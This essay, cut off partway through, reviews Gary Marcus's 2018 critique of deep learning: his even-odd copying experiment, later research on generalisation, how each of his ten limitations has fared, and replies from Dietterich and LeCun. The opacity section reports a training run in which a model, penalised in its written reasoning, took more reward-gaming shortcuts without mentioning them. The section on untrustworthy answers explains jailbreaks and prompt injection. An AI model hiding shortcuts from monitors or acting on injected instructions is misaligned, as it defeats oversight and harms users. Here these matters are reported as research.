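# Gary Marcus's "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) and the debate it started

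## What did the paper argue, and which experiment carries the argument?

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then at New York University, posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, a 27-page paper on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Marcus lists ten limitations of the technique and argues that researchers must supplement it with others to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that handle unfamiliar problems as flexibly as people do.

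A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, with weighted connections from each layer to the next. Input units hold numbers that stand for pixels, words or digits. Each later unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its own number, called its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has many of them. Training starts with random weights. In supervised learning, the usual method in 2018, people supply the right answer for each example. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and another, gradient descent, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

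Most of the ideas behind deep learning are old. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) traces them from McCulloch and Pitts's artificial neurons in 1943, through Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958, to backpropagation in the 1980s. By 2012 there was enough data and computing power to make deep learning practical. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million adjustable parameters on roughly a million labelled photographs. It set a new standard on ImageNet, a test of sorting pictures into about a thousand categories. Advances in speech recognition and translation followed, and companies spent billions of dollars competing for people who could build such systems.

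Marcus had been criticising neural networks since the 1990s. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) argued that the mind computes with variables and rules, much as algebra does, and that the networks then popular in psychology could not explain how. He and his colleagues had also found that seven-month-old infants, after two minutes of invented sentences such as "ga na ga", attended longer to sentences with a different pattern, though every test word was new to them. In 2012 he wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need. In October 2017 he debated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at New York University on how much innate structure AI requires. The paper came out three months later.

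### The thesis and its scope

Marcus distinguishes two kinds of generalisation, interpolation, which fills in answers between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond the region they cover. He argues that neural networks interpolate well but have no general way of extrapolating. He calls the region where they succeed the training space, and in 2018 he describes it loosely as a cloud of points around the training examples. His earlier paper *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) defines it more strictly. A new input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any value never appeared. Some later experiments count as extrapolation under the loose description but not under the strict one.

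Marcus sees many of the ten limitations as this one problem in different settings. He names four: the need for large amounts of data, the ease with which altered inputs fool a network, difficulty with open-ended inference, and difficulty with transfer. He does not say this of all ten, and the opacity of neural networks would be hard to explain this way.

Marcus hedges his criticisms. Nine of the ten limitations have "thus far" in their headings, and the tenth, that deep learning presumes a stable world, has "may be problematic". He writes that none of the problems comes from a flaw in the underlying mathematics, and that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. He wants to keep deep learning as one tool among several.

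Marcus narrows the subject further in a footnote. He treats deep learning mainly as a way of classifying patterns, which was its main use at the time, and excludes generative models, such as those that create synthetic images. Large language models (LLMs) generate text, so the footnote limits how far the paper can be read as a forecast about them. The paper can still be partly judged against LLMs, because Marcus later considers networks that learn from unlabelled video by predicting the next frame, which is close to learning from text by predicting the next word. He expects such systems to still need large amounts of data and lack explicit variables, and he doesn't see them as progress towards open-ended inference.

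### Copying even numbers

Marcus illustrates his thesis in its simplest form with experiments he ran in 1997. He tested whether neural networks could learn the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The networks were fully connected, with a single hidden layer and one input unit and one output unit for each binary digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. Marcus trained them on even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0, and tested them on both even and odd numbers. They copied the even numbers, including some he had left out of training, but always failed on odd numbers. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would return 14 (1110).

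The version in the 1998 paper used ten digits. When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 possible patterns, it learned to copy every one, which showed it could represent the function. When he trained it on only the even half, it always output 0 as the last digit. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. People he informally asked about a five-digit version consistently answered 11111 for 11111.

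The cause lies in the rule by which backpropagation adjusts a weight. For the connection from a unit *a* to an output unit *j*, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of *j* × activation of *a*

error signal of *j* = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The change to each weight between the input layer and the hidden layer is likewise a product that includes the activation of the sending unit. The last input unit has an activation of 0 for every even number, so its outgoing weights never change from their random starting values, no matter how many even numbers the network is trained on.

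The last output unit, by contrast, has a target of 0 in every training example. If its output early in training is 0.6, the error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.144. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from a hidden unit whose activation is 0.7 falls by about 0.05. Every later example lowers the weight further, until the unit stays off almost regardless of the input. The formula contains no term for the other output units, so what they learn about copying doesn't affect this one. In the test, 1111 turns on an input unit whose connections still have random weights, and the last output unit has learned to stay off.

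Hidden units do respond to errors from all the outputs, so the outputs have some influence on one another. In *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) argues that this is not enough, because each output must still learn its own mapping from the hidden layer. He also addresses the natural objection that nobody should expect much from an input unit that has never been on. He built a network that could either copy a binary number or invert it (turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1), with an extra input to switch between the two jobs. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers but to copy only the even ones. Inverting the odd numbers turned on the input for the last digit many times, but the network still could not copy 1111.

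Marcus cared about this toy problem because he thought language was full of cases like it. In the networks he was criticising, each word had its own unit. He trained one on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and found that it could not complete "a blicket is a", though a person would say "blicket". Because each word had its own unit, a network trained on 999 words in that pattern would still fail on the thousandth.

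### Two rules that fit the same data

It is less clear that 14 is a mistake. At least two rules agree with everything in the training set:

| Input | In training? | Copy the number | Copy it, but set the last digit to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 (2) | yes | 0010 | 0010 |
| 1100 (12) | yes | 1100 | 1100 |
| 1111 (15) | no | 1111 | 1110 |

With four binary digits there are eight odd inputs, and each could go to any of sixteen outputs, so about 4.3 billion functions match the even numbers perfectly.

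Marcus knew this. In 1998 he wrote out the second rule and called the network's response "a perfectly reasonable induction", and in his book he stresses that there is "no flaw in the training algorithm itself". His complaint was that people choose a different rule. The experiment therefore tests inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to settle on one rule among the many that fit the data. This is a narrower result than "neural networks cannot extrapolate", because the bias depends on the network's design and on how the data are coded, and engineers can change both.

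Marcus accepts that one such change, convolution, works. LeCun described it in 1989, and most image-recognition networks came to use it. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so the network processes a circle in one corner the same way as a circle in another. Marcus grants that this solves one class of problems similar to the one he raises, but says the solution is not general.

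In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) tried the even-odd task within months of Marcus's paper. A plain network failed, and each of four small changes fixed it. One was convolution. Another swapped the code so that the digit 0 became the number 1, which they call a cheap hack. The last input was then always on in training, so training could adjust its weight. A third put a constraint on the weights as a whole. The fourth turned the binary digits into a single number before any learning, which they say avoids the central difficulty. They also point out that the problem in its general form has no unique solution.

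In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) found that, over 100 training runs, a fully connected network got 12% of the odd numbers right and a convolutional one got 100%. The 12% is presumably due to luck with the random starting weights. The fully connected network can compute every function that the convolutional one can, so the gain came entirely from ruling functions out. Mitchell and Bowers suggest that people find the task easy for a similar reason, since they can see that the input and output are both strings of digits and that the positions correspond. They expect that people would struggle too if the digits were replaced with arbitrary symbols in a scrambled order.

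Other work shows how much depends on such choices. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) found that convolutional networks of up to ten layers could learn to copy images from a single example, while fully connected ones could not do it reliably even after 60,000. In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) tested whether networks could tell if two unseen items were equal. Standard designs never got above 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but adding units built for comparison brought accuracy close to perfect. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) adds that networks cannot generalise outside the training set when each item has its own unit, but can do so to some extent when items share units.

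All this shows that Marcus was right about the networks he tested. It also partly supports his wider point, because in most of these repairs a person noticed the relevant structure and built it in. Whether a general-purpose network can learn such structure from data is a harder question.

### Transformers

Today's LLMs are based on the transformer, a design from 2017. Its main component, attention, compares every position in the input with every other position and uses the results to determine what information moves between them.

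Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, take up Marcus's 1998 argument directly. They train networks on patterns such as "two equal symbols" and "two different symbols", and test them on symbols that never occurred in training. They prove that fully connected networks fail this test however much training data they get. Such a network treats AA as no more similar to BB than to BC, because neither pair shares a symbol with AA. Attention in effect computes a table of which positions match, and that table is the same for AA and BB. They also prove that, for a simplified, very wide transformer with only its last layer trained, the error on unseen symbols shrinks towards zero as the training examples grow in number and variety. In practice, transformers needed a great many examples to learn even simple patterns.

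That result covers tasks in which the answer is a label. When the answer is an unseen symbol, as in Marcus's own task, they found that the standard transformer fails even at copying, and does worse as it gets larger. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head (each of the parallel units that do the comparing) fixes this. Some heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a similar structure after ordinary training on text, so large models may learn on their own the structure that the small ones lacked.

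*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account of why networks return 14. It studies networks trained with one input bit frozen, so that many functions fit the training data. It proves that several simple kinds of network tend to learn the fitting function of lowest degree, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together, and observes the same tendency in some transformers. If *x*₁ is always 1 in training, a network meant to learn *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃*x*₄ learns *x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ and ignores *x*₁. By that measure, "always off" is simpler than "copy the last digit" because it uses no input at all, so one should expect 1110.

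The preference for low degree has exceptions. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a standard transformer was trained to report whether all the bits in a string were 1, using data in which the last five bits were always 1. It was right every time when tested on strings whose only 0 was among those five. This is extrapolation even by Marcus's strict definition. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the preference can also disappear when the data are coded as integers. Researchers are still working out when it holds. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026), for example, uses four tasks of this type.

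Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested interpolation in another way. He trained small transformers to predict a row of binary cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule, and hid the outcome for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. He chose the rule so that every pattern differing from the hidden one in a single cell has the opposite outcome, which guarantees that methods based on similarity get it wrong. The transformers recovered the missing outcome in 8 of 80 short runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks only blend nearby examples. But each cell had been both 0 and 1 in training, so the hidden pattern lies inside the training space as Marcus defined it in 1998. Training also provided indirect evidence of the hidden outcome, because a wrong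 guess caused errors in later predictions that did count in training, whereas Marcus's experiment provided no evidence about the odd numbers.

His defenders reply that success on new items doesn't answer his argument. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), a trained network holds a record of outcomes, which more data can extend, whereas algebra supplies an operation that works for any value from the start. That seems right for the fully connected networks of 1997. The distinction fits attention less well, because checking whether two positions match works the same way for any symbol, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn from examples to use this check on symbols it was never trained on.

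## Which of the ten limitations still hold?

By the standard Marcus set in 2018, one of his ten limitations no longer holds, because deep learning systems can now draw open-ended inferences. Opacity and untrustworthy answers remain limitations, and the other seven have eased by varying amounts. Most of the progress came from LLMs. Many LLMs now run inside software that gives them memory, web search and the ability to run code, so a good result for the whole system can overstate what the network can do alone.

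### 1. Data hunger

Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads the definition can tell at once whether they have a schmister. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

LLMs do have such a mechanism. An LLM given the definition in its prompt can pick out the schmisters in a described family without any change to its weights. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared this kind of learning with people's. They taught 25 people an invented language from 14 examples, in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. On new instructions, people followed the rules of the language 80.7% of the time. The best of ten small transformers, given the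 same examples, scored 82.4%.

But that transformer had first been trained on 100,000 other tasks of the same kind. LLMs also do most of their learning in advance, and from far more data than a child gets. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that developers typically train them on trillions of words, whereas children reach adult-like syntax by the age of five after hearing about 50 million. That ratio of at least 20,000 to one somewhat exaggerates the difference, because an LLM also learns chemistry, law and dozens of languages.

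The BabyLM research competition allows a closer comparison by limiting models to 10 million or 100 million words. In the main test, a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in each of thousands of pairs. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% with the smaller allowance and 86% with the larger, compared with nearly 90% for individual people. Results were much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from what children hear, where a model trained on 10 million words scored 65% and guessing gives 50%. Most of the models had also trained on the same text several times. But children have help that text lacks, such as gestures and objects in view, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair to the models either.

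Data hunger is now less of a limitation. A trained system can learn a new concept from a single sentence, but training it still takes far more data than a child needs.

### 2. Transfer

Marcus warned against taking the word "deep" to mean that the networks understand what they learn. His main example was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A popular video credited DeepMind's game-playing network with realising that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the network had learned only what to do in particular situations it had practised heavily.

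His evidence came from Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*. They trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's network, on standard Breakout and then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and uses them to plan. These are the average scores per game:

| Altered version | A3C, image only | A3C, image plus object information | Schema Networks |
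|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in mid-screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Schema Networks scored 36.33 on the standard game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the size of its drop is unknown.

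Marcus's second piece of evidence came from tests of reading comprehension. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One paragraph said that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII as quarterback at age 38. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", one system changed its correct answer, "John Elway", to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75% to 36%.

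That drop is a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried up to five distractors for each question and kept whichever lowered the score most. With a single random distractor, the sixteen systems averaged about 47%, while people fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%, so the weakness was real. But it wasn't unique to deep learning, since one of the sixteen systems was a simple logistic regression, and its score also fell by more than half in the worst-case test.

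The best recent test of transfer is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that by September the model had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

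How much credit the model deserves is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets long. This seems reasonable to allow, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, which does more than this, raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on games that were already public.

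Part of the original difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the games as closely as possible in text and found that Google's Gemini needed a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapted harness and 72.56% for the winner of a contest whose entries had to run offline.

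This is a much harder test than moving a paddle, and current systems pass it. The limitation is much reduced, but superficial features of a problem can still cause a model to make mistakes. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) found that a model was more than twice as likely to get a maths problem wrong when they added a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives.

### 3. Hierarchical structure

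Sentences contain clauses, which can contain further clauses. Marcus argued that the language networks of 2018 treated a sentence as just a sequence of words and had to rely on poor substitutes for this nested structure, such as word position.

Marcus cited an experiment from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best result was 20.8%.

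In the best-known version, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but included every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best one got 1.2% right. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the action LTURN also occurs in many other training commands, such as "walk left". Accuracy on "jump" rose to 38.3% when training included 8 combined "jump" commands, and to 88.4% with 32. The networks therefore learned the pattern gradually, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would need only one example.

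Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN doesn't always measure the generalisation it was designed for, and that networks that do well on it can fail to turn actions back into commands.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem with a standard transformer. They kept changing what the words meant during training, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples it was given. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 99.8%, but the same network got all the longer sequences wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, which is close to Marcus's point about the training space. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) adds that many of the near-perfect results on such tests depend on extra training data or on special designs that nobody has shown to work at scale.

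Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) set a harder test in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* They trained transformers to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. After 30 million examples, the largest solved 79.6% of ordinary test problems but only 55.3% of problems chosen to include moves that cancel or hide each other's effects. It solved 15.8% of the hardest group, most of which needed more moves than any training example. Size helped a great deal, since the smallest network solved only 16.1% of the chosen problems. The largest had only 88 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the leading LLMs.

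Those LLMs handle hierarchy well in practice, so this limitation is reduced. They write long sentences with nested clauses and working programs with loops inside functions. The small-scale experiments suggest that this ability comes from scale and varied training, and that the network's design doesn't guarantee it.

### 4. Open-ended inference

Marcus granted that networks could find an answer stated in a passage, but they did far worse when they had to combine several sentences or draw on background knowledge. None came close to human accuracy at open-ended inference. A human reader knows, for example, that "John promised Mary to leave" means John will go, while "John promised to leave Mary" means he will leave her.

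Elsewhere in the paper, Marcus lists questions that people find trivial, such as whether a polyester shirt could go into a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried such questions with deep learning. Today's chatbots answer them easily, but that proves little by itself, because the questions have been in print since 2015 and may be in the training data.

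Results on the Winograd Schema Challenge are better evidence. The challenge tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Marcus co-wrote with Kocijan, Davis and others, reports that systems based on language models had passed 90% accuracy by 2019. LLMs have since gone well beyond everyday inference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. LLMs still make mistakes in reasoning, but the limitation Marcus described has been overcome.

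### 5. Opacity

In ordinary software, a programmer can look up a variable called "last_character_typed" and see what it holds, but in a neural network they find only a number at a certain position in a certain layer. Marcus cited no experiment for this point and didn't need one, since most researchers agreed. He was unsure how much this opacity mattered in the long run, but expected it to cause trouble with debugging and in fields such as medicine and finance, where people want to know the reasons for a decision.

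Researchers have since learned to trace parts of what happens inside an LLM. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a substitute for one of the company's models out of components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model took the intermediate step, and an example of the multi-step inference that Marcus found lacking.

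The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also showed that a model's own explanations can be wrong. When the model added two numbers, one path estimated the size of the sum and another computed the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation described carrying the one, as taught in schools.

That matters because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a much easier way to understand them. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose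 from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the reasoning look better while making it less informative, and Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes there.

Opacity is still a limitation. Researchers have far better tools for studying networks than they had in 2018, but the networks are far larger, and the evidence that is easiest to read is reliable only if training does not target it.

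### 6. Prior knowledge

Marcus complained that deep learning researchers preferred to let networks learn everything from scratch, even when the knowledge already existed. For example, one network that learned to predict whether towers of blocks would fall wasn't given Newton's laws and had to approximate them from pixels. He blamed a culture of contests in which everything needed to solve a problem is supplied. He wrote that problems in life aren't like that, and that no training set would tell us how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.

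LLMs' training data does contain such advice, along with Newton's laws and a large part of what people have written down, and users can supply more in the prompt. This meets most of the practical complaint, so the limitation is reduced. But there is still no way to ensure that an LLM always applies a given piece of knowledge. A physics simulator applies Newton's laws at every step because a programmer wrote them in, whereas an LLM can state a law correctly and then break it. Having the model write and run a simulation helps, but the model must still set it up properly.

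### 7. Causation and correlation

Taller children know more words because children grow as they learn. Marcus wrote that a network can easily pick up this correlation but has no built-in way to represent the reason for it.

He offered no experiment under this heading, but the Breakout study includes a relevant one. Kansky and colleagues trained Schema Networks and A3C on a version in which hitting bricks of some colours earned a point and hitting others lost one, with the colours scattered at random. Then they put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. Schema Networks targeted the good side and averaged 5.77 points. A3C favoured neither side, apparently because it hadn't learned that colour mattered, and averaged −3.80, or 1.55 with object information.

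An LLM can explain the link between height and vocabulary, but it may only be repeating what people have written. ARC-AGI-3 is more informative, because a player has to find out what causes what by trying things. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them and planning its moves. This is causal learning, but in small artificial worlds where experiments are easy to run. Finding causes is much harder in medical or economic records, where nobody can rerun events and every statistical method needs assumptions that don't come from the data. Marcus was right that nothing in the training procedure separates cause from correlation. But systems trained this way can learn to tell them apart in some settings, so the limitation is reduced.

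### 8. A stable world

Deep learning should work best where the rules never change, as in the board game Go, and less well in politics or economics, where the rules do change. Marcus cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, as a warning. It did well at first, then badly misjudged the peak of the 2013 season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

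Google Flu Trends used a simple statistical model of search terms rather than deep learning, so the risk it shows applies to any method that learns from past data, including deep learning.

LLMs face the same risk, because their weights normally stay fixed after training while the world changes. Web search lets them look up newer facts, but it doesn't always work. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. This limitation has been reduced, mostly by the software around the network.

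### 9. Answers that cannot be fully trusted

Marcus's most memorable examples are errors in image recognition. Neural networks had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, and a sticker-covered parking sign for a well-stocked refrigerator. Researchers had lightly defaced stop signs so that a network classified them as speed limit signs, and had 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Researchers had known about such adversarial examples since 2013, and Marcus noted that four years of work had produced no robust solution.

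There is still no robust solution to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues set a record by correctly classifying 74% of small pictures that an attacker had subtly altered. They estimate that even people would level off near 90%, because some alterations change what the picture seems to show. The gap between 74% and 90% is considerable for a task with only ten categories.

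Attacks on LLMs are usually text. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, and a "prompt injection" hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against these attacks. According to the original papers, most of the defences stopped almost every attack. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Prompt injection may do more harm than a misread photograph, because a model that can send emails or run code may act on the hidden instructions.

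LLMs also give false answers when nobody is attacking them, as they did in the voting test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. Better scoring could reduce such errors, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. This limitation remains, and it matters more than in 2018 because people rely on the systems for more.

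### 10. Difficulty of engineering

In 2014 a team at Google called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt". They meant that a machine learning system is easy to build for limited conditions but hard to keep working when conditions change. Marcus also cited the researcher Léon Bottou, who argued that engineers can build an aeroplane out of parts whose performance they can guarantee, but machine learning offers no comparable guarantees.

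Building things with deep learning has become much easier. A developer can often adapt an LLM to a new job by describing the job in plain English. In 2018, the same job might have needed a new network and thousands of labelled examples. LLMs also do engineering themselves. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

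This limitation is reduced, but engineers still have no guarantee of how a model will behave in a new setup and have to find out by trial. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI then tripled the score by changing two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other compressed that reasoning when it grew long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

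## How did deep learning researchers answer?

Deep learning researchers began replying on Twitter within 72 hours, and the exchange went on for two years. Some argued that Marcus had misdescribed deep learning, and others said they already knew about the limits he listed. From late 2018 the argument was mostly about how to build machines that reason.

### A new style of programming

The fullest early reply came from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who had chaired NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, he posted at least ten tweets and called the paper disappointing. In the first, included in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*, he complained that Marcus barely addressed successes such as translation and played down ImageNet by calling it "very finite".

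Dietterich argued that networks learn their own internal representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. He wrote that a translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then generates the translation, and that it does this better than anything symbolic AI had produced.

In his paper, Marcus grants that networks form their own representations, such as units that respond to horizontal lines, and he counts translation among the field's major advances. But translation fits awkwardly with his argument that understanding language can't be reduced to choosing from a finite set of categories, and that deep learning was therefore "a square peg slammed into a round hole". A translation network chooses repeatedly from a finite vocabulary, as LLMs do, so it can produce sentences that nobody has written before. Although a good translation doesn't prove that the network understood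 the original, it shows that repeated classification can do much more than that passage suggests.

Dietterich also called deep learning "essentially a new style of programming", in which people assemble a system from reusable parts, such as convolution and memory units, and training sets the weights. On this view, a failure in 2018 might only mean that nobody had yet found the right parts.

Marcus welcomed much of this work, and he and Dietterich each claimed some of the same research for their own side. Marcus's paper had already listed several such systems as steps towards the hybrids he wanted, including the differentiable neural computer, a network that learns to use a separate memory. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay in Nautilus, he added that differentiable programming, Dietterich's name for the new style, was a little like a scheme from *The Algebraic Mind*. In that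 scheme, banks of units hold codes for the values of variables.

Dietterich's description still fits, since the transformer is another reusable part. But it also broadens the term "deep learning". If any trainable component counts, including one that stores and retrieves variables, it is very hard to show that deep learning is insufficient.

### The supervised-learning objection

LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". But one of the four directions Marcus recommended was unsupervised learning, which he credited to LeCun and Hinton. The others were hybrid systems, ideas from psychology and harder tests.

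Marcus did distinguish deep learning from supervised learning, which relies on labelled data. He writes in section 5.1 of the paper that deep learning can work without labels, and one of his examples, predicting the next frame of a video, is a method LeCun favoured. The Atari systems Marcus criticised also learned without labels, using game scores instead.

LeCun had a stronger case about the evidence. Marcus gave many examples of networks trained on labels or scores, but he covered learning by prediction in a few sentences and cited no test of it. Some Reddit users similarly complained that he had ignored image generators and methods that need few or no examples, though he had acknowledged in a footnote that he was leaving out generative models.

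Most of the paper describes networks as they were in 2018, but in those few sentences Marcus considers unsupervised learning, whose most important results were still to come. He says it would not "inherently solve" the problems he had listed. He doubted that it would resolve the problems with data, variables and open-ended inference, and he saw no advance in interpretability or ease of debugging. This became one of the paper's most testable claims because LLMs learn by predicting the next word, which is a form of unsupervised learning.

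Marcus tried an early version of the test himself in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), where he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 short passages to continue. In one, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the new total at seventeen. In another, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's, and GPT-2 said they were "at my mom's house". It gave the right kind of answer each time, a number, then a place, but did not keep track of the facts. Marcus thought that more data and better designs would help, but that the field needed "a more fundamental rethink".

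Marcus was wrong about open-ended inference, since current LLMs easily answer questions that require it. He was right that deep learning needs a lot of data, and largely right that its models are hard to interpret and debug. Researchers still dispute whether LLMs have anything like explicit variables.

The test is imperfect because Marcus was writing about video, and because developers train LLMs further after they have learned to predict text, so prediction alone can't explain their reasoning. Still, LeCun was right about where much of the progress would come from. He, Bengio and Hinton had written in *Nature* in 2015 that they expected unsupervised learning to become far more important.

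### Known limits and unproved limits

Other critics said Marcus was telling practitioners what they already knew. When he urged people on Twitter to stop pretending that object recognition was solved, one critic asked him to name a single researcher who was pretending. LeCun added sarcastically that Facebook had a huge team "pretending" to work on it. *Deep Learning Part 1 Not as Deep as You Think* (2019), from the machine learning company BigML, made the point more gently. It described Marcus and LeCun as often talking past each other, with LeCun basically agreeing with Marcus "in a way that's unsatisfying for Marcus".

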